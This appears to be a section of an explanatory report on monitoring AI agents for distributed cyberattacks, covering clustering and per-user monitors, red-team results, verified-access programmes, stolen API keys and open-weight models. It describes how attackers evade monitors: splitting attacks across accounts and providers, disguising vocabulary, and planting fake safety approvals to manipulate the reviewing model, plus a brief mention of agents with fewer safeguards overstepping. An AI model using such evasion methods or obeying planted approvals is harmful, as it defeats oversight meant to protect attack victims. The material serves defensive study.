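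A request goes to the language model if its own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. It also goes there if the highest scores in its cluster add up to more than a threshold and several of them are fairly high individually. Requiring several fairly high scores prevents one alarming session from sending the whole cluster's requests to the model.

In an invented example, five accounts each ask an agent for a small job on the same company's booking system. A single session goes to review if its score reaches 0.7. A cluster of sessions goes to review if its five highest scores total at least 2.2 and each is at least 0.3.

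| Session | Account | Score | Cluster total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | B | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3 | C | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| 4 | D | 0.55 | 1.90 |
| 5 | E | 0.50 | 2.40 |

No session reaches 0.7, so a monitor that checks one session at a time lets all five through. The fifth session takes the cluster past 2.2, and the language model reads all five together. It may detect that they are parts of a break-in and refuse the fifth request, but the other four accounts already have their answers. If an honest developer of the booking system then opens a session that lands in the same cluster, that request also goes to review, and the language model has to distinguish it from the others.

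Speed was the reason for using clusters. The cost of handling one request is

*T*ₜ = O(1) + O(*dM*ₜ + *M*ₜ log *M*ₜ) + *q*ₜ*C*.

O(1) is the standard monitor's fixed amount of computation. The middle term covers comparing an embedding of length *d* with *M*ₜ cluster centres and sorting the results. *C* is the computation needed for the language model's review, and *q*ₜ is 1 if the request goes to review and 0 otherwise. With a million stored sessions in 10,000 clusters, matching takes 10,000 comparisons. Comparing the request with every stored session would take a million, and rebuilding the clusters from scratch would take about a trillion.

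### Recall, speed and false refusals

Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks among public recordings of agents doing harmless coding and web tasks, and repeated the test five times with new background traffic. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini.

| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
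|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The standard monitor did better here than the 20% in the earlier experiment, perhaps partly because the tasks differed and partly because a campaign with many sessions gives a monitor many chances to refuse something. But one refusal doesn't necessarily end an attack.

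The last two rows show the clearest benefit. To catch 85% of campaigns, the stateful monitor refused fewer than half as many harmless conversations. But it still refused 4.30% of them, or one in 23. Even the lowest rate in the table would produce 14,700 refusals per million harmless conversations, far more than there are real attacks. A provider would probably need to use this monitor to select cases for closer inspection, or set its thresholds much higher and miss more attacks.

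The test's policy may have added to the false alarms. It banned all exploit tasks of the kind used in hacking competitions. Brown and colleagues adopted this ban for the experiment and don't recommend it to providers. On the other hand, the background sessions were mostly ordinary programming and web browsing. A service with many security professionals as customers would have more legitimate sessions that resemble attacks.

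Brown and colleagues also counted how many harmful steps an attacker took before a refusal. In the heavier traffic, their figure for the slowest detections fell about 30%, from 37.2 steps to 25.4. They counted a missed campaign at its full length, so this figure improves when the monitor catches more campaigns as well as when it catches them sooner.

Few users would notice a delay, because about 99% of requests were handled nearly as fast as with the standard monitor. Only the rest had to wait for the language model's review.

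More background traffic made detection harder. With ten harmless conversations per attack conversation, the stateful monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns while refusing at most 3.09% of harmless conversations. With a hundred, it had to refuse 4.30% to catch 85.0%. The larger test had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, a far higher share of attacks than a provider would expect. It is unknown how well the monitor would work with one attack in 10,000 sessions, or one in a million.

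### Two months of attacks on the monitor

A six-member red team, including co-authors of the paper, attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user names. They could see each session's suspicion score and cluster, and could erase the monitor's records and start again. Real attackers have none of these advantages, but may have more time and a stronger motive.

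The red team found that different names and vocabulary could make related sessions look unrelated. Pieces of one attack then landed in neighbouring clusters, and no cluster collected enough evidence. The researchers then let the monitor draw on several related clusters. The red team also found that ambiguous sessions could stay in a cluster's records too long and cause false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and sends only the most suspicious records to review.

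Some attackers targeted the reviewing model by planting fake safety approvals in the text it would read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Any system that lets a language model read attackers' text is open to this kind of attack, and combining sessions can make the problem worse. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) describes tests of other monitors in which messages that were harmless in their own sessions formed an instruction to the monitor when it read them one after another.

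The red team also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop one usually try many variants, and they kept reusing these under new user names. The monitor flagged requests more often when there was more related activity in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flag rate stopped rising after a few thousand tokens. Such monitoring could help against people like the amateur who breached 14 companies, who usually got past a refusal by rewording his request.

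Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of an attack.

### Keeping a memory of each user

A simpler stateful monitor keeps a separate memory for each user. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested such a monitor on dangerous biology and cybersecurity questions that an attacking program had split into innocent-looking ones.

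The researchers stored the 30 most suspicious requests from a user's history, however old they were, and had a language model judge them together. Rereading only the most recent requests fails when an attacker mixes in harmless questions, because these push the suspicious ones out of the set being reread.

AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Judging users by their stored requests instead of each request separately raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a small classifier trained on similar attacks. Large numbers of harmless questions still caused many more false alarms.

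Some evidence supports keeping a short list of suspicious material rather than relying on a complete log. Azarafrooz gave Claude models either a complete log of many sessions or a ranked selection of up to 50 fragments. When the attacks were visible only across sessions, the models reading the complete log caught about half as many as in an easier set, even though the log fitted well within their context window. The models reading the ranked selection showed no similar drop. Each set had only 54 scenarios, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

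Per-user memory works only if an attacker stays with one account, and GTG-1002 did not. Clustering by content avoids this problem but can wrongly link people who do similar work independently.

### Watching a single conversation

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a monitor should read a conversation as it grows and judge the tasks in it together. Such a monitor has more evidence than a filter that sees only the latest message, and it needs no information about other users. In October 2026, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi retested such monitors, along with others, on about 6,200 simulated conversations between users, agents and tools in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*.

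On split attacks, a monitor that saw only the agent's current message had an AUC of 0.90, and one that read the whole conversation had 0.96. Both scores are high, but they don't measure when the monitors raised the alarm.

To measure that, Pramod and colleagues defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the attacker's goal. In one example, the window opens when the agent decides to send a phishing email and closes when the agent delivers the stolen data. With false alarms limited to 10% of harmless conversations, the monitors' first alarm fell inside the window in only 14 to 50% of split attacks. Most of the other alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves.

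Brown and colleagues' tests of the stateful monitor count any early refusal of an attacker as a success, while this benchmark does not count an alarm raised before the window opens. An early alarm is useful to a provider if the evidence points to an attack. But if the monitor reacts to preparatory steps that honest users also take, it will raise many false alarms in use, even if its catch rate in the laboratory is high. This problem is worse in distributed attacks, because each session may consist entirely of such steps.

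The monitors also raised false alarms. In one part of the benchmark, the agent refused as soon as the request turned harmful, but monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48% of these conversations with most of the models tested. A stateful monitor that stored these flags would count them as evidence against anyone later assigned to the same cluster.

One Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tools, so the conversations may be more uniform than real ones. False alarms are a more serious practical problem. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor based on Yueh-Han's work and found that it caught a fairly high share of split attacks but wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests.

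### Strangers who ask for the same thing

TwinGate works without account information. Its designers trained a small model to give similar embeddings to requests that serve the same malicious goal, even if they seem to be about different subjects. The system blocks a new request if its embedding is close enough to that of an earlier one. A second model recognises near-copies of earlier requests and repeats the earlier decision, so the system doesn't treat a popular harmless question as a coordinated attack.

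In its designers' tests, TwinGate stopped at least one piece in more than 76% of the malicious goals and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. This false-positive rate is much lower than the one Brown and colleagues reported for their monitor, but TwinGate's test used questions and instructions rather than agent sessions. When the designers tried to make TwinGate block innocent users by filling its memory with poisoned requests, the false-positive rate did not rise.

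Four months later, the same lead author published a much less favourable result. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added honest users who wanted exactly the same pieces of code as the attacker. Suppose three accounts ask for pieces A, B and C. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers who will not. If the provider sees the same requests, accounts and timing in both cases, no monitor can distinguish them, so it can't block the attacker without also blocking the strangers.

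For an attacker who makes one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate that even an ideal monitor can guarantee is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the number of honest requests the provider is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. In the researchers' data, there were 11,393 honest requests for the same code, and *D* was 1,998. If the provider blocks at most 1% of the 11,393, *B* is about 114, and the attacker succeeds about 94% of the time.

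The result improves if honest users have established accounts and attackers must use new ones. Blocking newcomers could then stop every attack that tries each piece only once, while denying about 0.8% of honest requests. But the advantage disappears when attackers retry. At a similar setting, they succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with sixteen.

Sun and colleagues also tested ten actual policies on 91 tasks, including versions of TwinGate and of the clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1% of the honest requests for the same code and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, the clustering monitor blocked nothing, and every attack succeeded. The monitor was good at distinguishing relevant code from unrelated requests, but it failed because it had no evidence of who would combine the answers.

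These results don't contradict those of Brown and colleagues. The lowest false-positive rate they published for their monitor was 1.47%, which would also have exceeded Sun and colleagues' limits. The harmless traffic in Brown and colleagues' study was also mostly unrelated to the attacks, which made the attackers easier to distinguish from other users.

Real coding agents probably fall between the two tests. Sun and colleagues' monitors had access only to requests for code, while an agent's provider can also see commands and the target's replies. Five strangers may all ask how to process a login file, but they are unlikely to be examining the same company's server. But the company's own staff might all be examining it, or students might be working on the same practice machine, and a monitor could easily mistake either group for one attacker.

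Banning every account in a cluster could cut off a whole class of students because one of them was an attacker. Sun and colleagues suggest adding evidence from outside the conversation, such as payment details or reliable links between accounts. They also suggest making it harder to create new identities or make repeated attempts.

### The privacy cost

A provider has to store sessions to connect them. The monitor by Brown and colleagues stores excerpts from suspicious conversations and shows the reviewing model excerpts from different customers together. This creates a privacy risk, because coding sessions can contain unpublished source code, passwords and personal data, and most of the people in a suspicious cluster may be innocent.

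Storing embeddings instead of text exposes less information, but the provider still keeps a record of what people asked. The TwinGate paper argues that keeping these records indefinitely violates privacy principles and would also exhaust storage. One GPU could hold about six million requests before the system slowed sharply.

If a monitor deletes its records quickly, an attacker can evade it by waiting between steps. TwinGate's designers tested this by spacing the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible. TwinGate saves space by merging similar records and deleting those that have gone longest without a match. It lost little detection performance when it kept records equal to a quarter of the traffic, but performance fell noticeably at 15% and badly at 10%.

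This suggests that a provider can delete much of what it collects, but not that it can delete everything after a short time.

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against relying on their high AUC figures to block real traffic. Their results also show that the number of false alarms matters for privacy, because each one may lead an employee to read an honest user's conversation.

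### Attacks spread over several providers

Even a perfect monitor covers only its own company's traffic. In the booking-system example, suppose the attacker sends two sessions to one provider, two to another and one to a third. The cluster totals are 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50, all far below 2.2, so no one reviews any of the sessions. Attackers already use more than one provider, as the Mexican breaches and the exploit_agent system showed.

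AI companies share some intelligence. *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, threats, and worrying new capabilities. Taking part is voluntary. According to the Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*, the exchange includes information about advanced cyber threats. Anthropic also published its September 2026 cases partly so that other developers could recognise similar patterns.

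Sharing information between companies works best when the information stays useful for weeks, such as a jailbreak technique or the address of an attacker's server. It could help a second company find accounts that belong to a known group. To stop a new distributed attack before it finishes, companies would have to compare suspicious sessions within minutes, before any of them knew an attack was under way. They would therefore be giving competitors information about customers who are mostly innocent. Sharing only the addresses of systems that appear to be under attack would reveal less, but it would still expose the clients of security firms, because those firms test their clients' systems.

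The exchange also does not include every model developer. In June 2026 testimony, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. DeepSeek, whose model the operators of the Hong Kong servers used, was not among them.

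## Verified access, stolen accounts and models outside provider control

The same security request may come from a hired tester or an intruder, and classifiers and monitors can't distinguish them from the request alone. In a verified-access programme, the provider also checks a customer's identity and work, then relaxes its blocks on security tasks for that customer. This works only if the person using an approved account is the one the provider approved, and it has no effect on models that attackers run themselves.

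### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began a pilot programme in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The programme is now part of Daybreak, the company's set of security products, and has had two tiers since August. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders, including individuals, and covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for organisations that do advanced work such as testing exploits.

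The tiers relax different safeguards. When OpenAI introduced Blue, it removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but kept the model's refusal training. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested both models on its own set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

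So Blue unlocked almost none of the riskiest requests, although these figures don't show how much it helped with everyday defence. Saebo and colleagues traced nearly all refusals by closed models to the providers' filters. The figures here also show that, on requests like OpenAI's, the model behind the filter would usually have refused anyway.

OpenAI is more cautious with its newest models. As of late November 2026, Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but customers needed Red to get fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved network addresses.

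Individuals who apply for Blue must be adults with a paid plan. They go through a government ID check, as described in Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, and must register a physical security key. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret can't leave the device, so a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Anyone who removes the key can lose access. At least once, OpenAI found a technical error in its identity verification process, withdrew access from the affected individuals and told them to apply again.

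Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell or share their access. OpenAI enforces these limits through monitoring and legal commitments, so it still relies partly on the user's word about a given target. It also warns that a model with fewer safeguards may overstep even when the user is honest, so it urges Daybreak customers to let an automatic reviewer check Codex's riskier actions instead of giving the agent full access.

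### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three tiers in October 2026. All three include the company's Mythos models, but different blocks remain in place at each tier. Independent researchers can therefore apply to use the kind of model that only about 50 organisations had in the spring.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | What applicants must show | Users |
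|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Who they are and what security work they do | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | A record of professional testing | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier still blocks | Up to 25 |

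A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can submit a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without either needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

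This is far better evidence than a claim typed into a prompt. It shows that a firm does security testing professionally, but not that a particular hospital has hired it. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and Anthropic relies on that confirmation. A dishonest member could still attack an organization that hasn't agreed to a test but, unlike an anonymous impostor, would have given Anthropic a verified identity and would usually leave stored records.

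Anthropic prohibits some work in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It normally requires both data retention and human review of automated alerts. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so most Bedrock customers can't join. Organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work, which leaves less evidence if somebody takes over one of their accounts.

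Besides checking an applicant's identity, Anthropic considers whether a government could force the applicant to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. These rules could exclude honest defenders because of where they work or who their customers are.

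People who don't qualify can still benefit from what the models find. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting users steer a model directly. The company's scanning product runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, so customers cannot ask for an exploit. A list of unrepaired flaws would also help an intruder, so this protection depends on customers scanning only their own code.

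### The head start from Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing was the first and most selective way Anthropic gave access to a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company moved quickly because models with similar abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to the project.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and its team considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers.

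Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and independent checks support its figures from this scan. The model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of them. They confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Most of the reports were recent, and some fixes may have gone uncounted. But several maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. A head start in finding flaws protects people only after someone has fixed them and users have installed the fixes.

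Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026) and has since begun moving members into the Specialized Access tier.

### What defenders say

Many defenders were getting frequent refusals from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and the programmes are partly a response to this. Defenders who get access are mostly positive, though the best-known endorsements come from people with a stake in the programmes. In OpenAI's launch announcement, Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security firm SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had taken less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. In SecurityBrief US, Mark Lambert of the software firm ArmorCode, which sells products that benefit from the access, praised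 Anthropic's programme because attackers "have never waited for permission to use powerful AI".

The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked a researcher one morning and that Anthropic approved the researcher's application for verified access within three hours. It describes the block as correct, but adds that early approvals seemed to favour people with public work, such as published research or conference talks. A capable defender working inside a hospital may have less public work to show.

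Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, although high demand is delaying Red Team decisions. Two days is a long wait during a break-in, so a security team needs to apply before one happens. Both companies also warn that some legitimate work will still be blocked after approval.

Helton, the practitioner whom Claude Code blocked in April, also objected to Anthropic hand-picking the organisations that could use Mythos. Critics gained another argument from events that month.

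### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that a few people from a private chat group began using Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and leaked information about the company's past practices to guess where the model was. The group reportedly still had access two weeks later but had not used the model for attacks.

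Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) questioned the value of such a limited release, noting that the group had gained access to Mythos before the US government's cybersecurity agency did.

David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, said a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access across the selected companies. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but the incident is not evidence of that. It does show that a provider has to control every contractor and supplier through which someone could reach the model, as well as choose its customers carefully.

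### Attacks run on other people's keys

Programs usually connect to a model with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to be charged. Anyone who obtains the key can use the account, so a thief can bypass any checks the provider made when the account was opened.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50014, stole AI keys from several organisations during their break-ins. They used one of these keys for about three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform, continued attacking a non-profit organisation and worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards.

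GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, attacked hotel booking and financial companies and tried to make between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from one victim's data. It then turned to the AI industry, planting instructions in a system that an AI vendor used for automated testing. The system handed over the vendor's keys for several providers, and the group's software automatically switched to these keys and continued attacking the vendor and others. Someone using the same servers then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, making small changes to the attack for each target.

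GTG-50020 wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and Anthropic says all of them failed. The company also says that nobody broke into its systems in any of these cases, and that the keys came from its customers. The chat group had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier a few months earlier, so GTG-50020 had some reason to try companies that work with Anthropic instead of Anthropic itself.

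Thieves sell stolen keys to brokers, who supply unofficial resellers of AI access. The resellers replace each key when it stops working. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' real Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

An attacker can therefore sell a stolen key or use it for computing power at the owner's expense, which matters when agents run for days. The key also provides cover, because the provider's records point to the owner. The French activist who attacked political organisations relied on this cover. It also undermines account monitoring, since a monitor that remembers each user's past requests would mix the thief's with the owner's. If the provider bans the account, the innocent customer loses service and the thief moves on to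 another key.

A key stolen from a verified defender would be worth even more, because it could come with relaxed safeguards. Anthropic hasn't reported such a theft, but the danger explains why both companies require much stronger account security from programme members than from ordinary customers.

### Making a stolen key less useful

| Measure | What it limits | How a thief might get around it |
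|---|---|---|
| Key rotation | How long a stolen key works | Steal the replacement from the same machine |
| Spending limit | How much computing one key provides | Stay under the limit or use more keys |
| Device binding | Use of a copied credential elsewhere | Work from inside the owner's system |
| Anomaly detection | Use that doesn't resemble the owner's | Blend in with the owner's requests |

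Anthropic requires programme members who use keys to replace them at least every seven days. If thefts happen at random times, a stolen key would work for three and a half days on average and seven at most, compared with the three weeks GTG-50014 had. But replacing keys does little while the thief still has access to the owner's machine. Anthropic describes malware, disguised as AI software, that kept collecting new credentials after victims reset the old ones.

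Spending limits reduce the free computing a thief gets from a stolen key but don't eliminate it. If a company normally spends $1,000 a day on a model and sets a limit of $1,500, a thief can use $500 a day without reaching the limit, or $10,000 a day with 20 such keys. A low limit works best on a key that its owner rarely uses, which is also the kind of key people forget to monitor.

Device binding addresses a basic weakness of keys, which is that anyone who copies one can use it. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic's Defense Access tier will no longer allow static keys. The company recommends that programs instead prove their identity through the platform they run on and receive a temporary credential. Beyond Identity, which sells similar protection, describes tying each agent's credential to its device or virtual machine so that the credential can't be used elsewhere. OpenAI's list of approved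 addresses for GPT-6 Cyber has a similar effect. None of these measures stops an intruder who sends requests from the owner's own server.

Hardware security keys protect people's accounts in the same way. In another scheme, GTG-50020 sent victims to imitation identity-check pages that passed everything on to the real service. When the victims completed the genuine check, the group captured the verified session. A hardware key prevents this at sign-in because it responds only to the genuine site, but it doesn't help if malware steals the session afterwards.

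Anomaly detection can catch a thief who gets past the other measures. A provider might notice that an account that normally summarises invoices has begun scanning networks. The account's owner can often judge better, because only the owner knows whether its staff were doing the scanning. Detection is harder when the thief divides the requests among many keys, as the French activist did, or when the owner is a security firm whose normal work looks like an attack.

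The strictest of these rules apply only to verified users. Anthropic advises everyone else to protect AI keys as carefully as the passwords to their most important systems and to buy access only through authorised sellers. A stolen key hides who is making the requests, but the provider's classifiers still check them, so theft alone doesn't let the thief do anything the account couldn't already do.

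### Models and frameworks that anyone can download

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need an account. How much this matters depends on how capable such models are and whether they comply with harmful requests.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months.

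The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out. How far open-weight models trail the US frontier depends on what an evaluator measures. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag for DeepSeek's model, but that figure covers general ability, not only hacking.

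Short tasks probably make the gap look smaller than it is in a complete attack. The two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July, on a simulated company network where an attack takes 32 steps. According to TechInformed, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the difference in skill is larger than the difference in steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found Kimi K3 well behind at developing exploits.

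The institutes judged that if someone directed Kimi K3 and gave it access to the network, it could by itself attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", which many organisations have.

Getting open-weight models to comply is hardly an obstacle for attackers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. Saebo and colleagues had similar results with three other open-weight models. The Decoder also reports that open-weight models are much cheaper to run, and that AISI expects defenders to have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

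The software around the model is also freely available. Anthropic found both GTG-50020 and the French activist using public attack frameworks such as PentAGI. GTG-50020 ran one against companies' live systems, where its agents looked for flaws and exploited them without supervision. No provider can withdraw these frameworks once people have copied them, and legitimate testers use them too.

### Whether this makes safeguards futile

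The case against provider safeguards is that they burden honest defenders with blocked requests but only inconvenience attackers. An attacker whom Claude refuses can download a model that will comply, connect it to a public framework and attack the many organisations with poor defences. Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model during its own investigation supports part of this argument.

The results on the simulated network support the view that open-weight models are worse tools for hard targets. If safeguards push an attacker from a model that reaches step 28 to one that reaches step 17, some attacks that would have succeeded will fail. This works only if the safeguards hold, and they must be most reliable on the strongest models.

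Attackers' behaviour offers some evidence that they prefer proprietary models to open-weight ones. GTG-50014 and GTG-50020 stole keys although they could have used open-weight models. This evidence is limited, because stolen keys are free while large open-weight models need expensive hardware, and because Anthropic can't see attackers who never use Claude. GTG-50020's long search for an unreleased model is stronger evidence, because the group already had free computing through its stolen keys.

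The other part of the reply is that safeguards give defenders time. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept that this advantage is temporary. OpenAI expects advanced hacking ability to spread beyond a few companies, and concludes that defenders need wide access to it. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, defenders have that long to prepare. By convention, a software maker has up to 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it. If a flaw were found at the start of that lead and repaired 90 days later, users would have one to four months to install the update before an equally capable open-weight model arrived.

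That estimate may be wrong in either direction. AISI doesn't offer its figures as a forecast, and the closed models it matched to GLM-5.2 came before Mythos Preview, which was a large advance. Defenders also keep finding flaws long after the first day. Maintainers had repaired only 14% of the serious flaws by May, and they could need far more than 90 days.

Pushing attackers towards open-weight models also makes it harder to warn their victims. Anthropic could warn the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign because the commands had passed through its servers. If the same group had used a downloaded model, the victims would have had to discover the break-ins themselves.

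Small organisations are the most exposed, because a model that anyone can download may already be able to break into them. Lindner expects them to struggle most to keep up. Most will never join a verified-access programme, but they can still benefit from one. For example, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and a small firm gets those fixes when it updates its browser.
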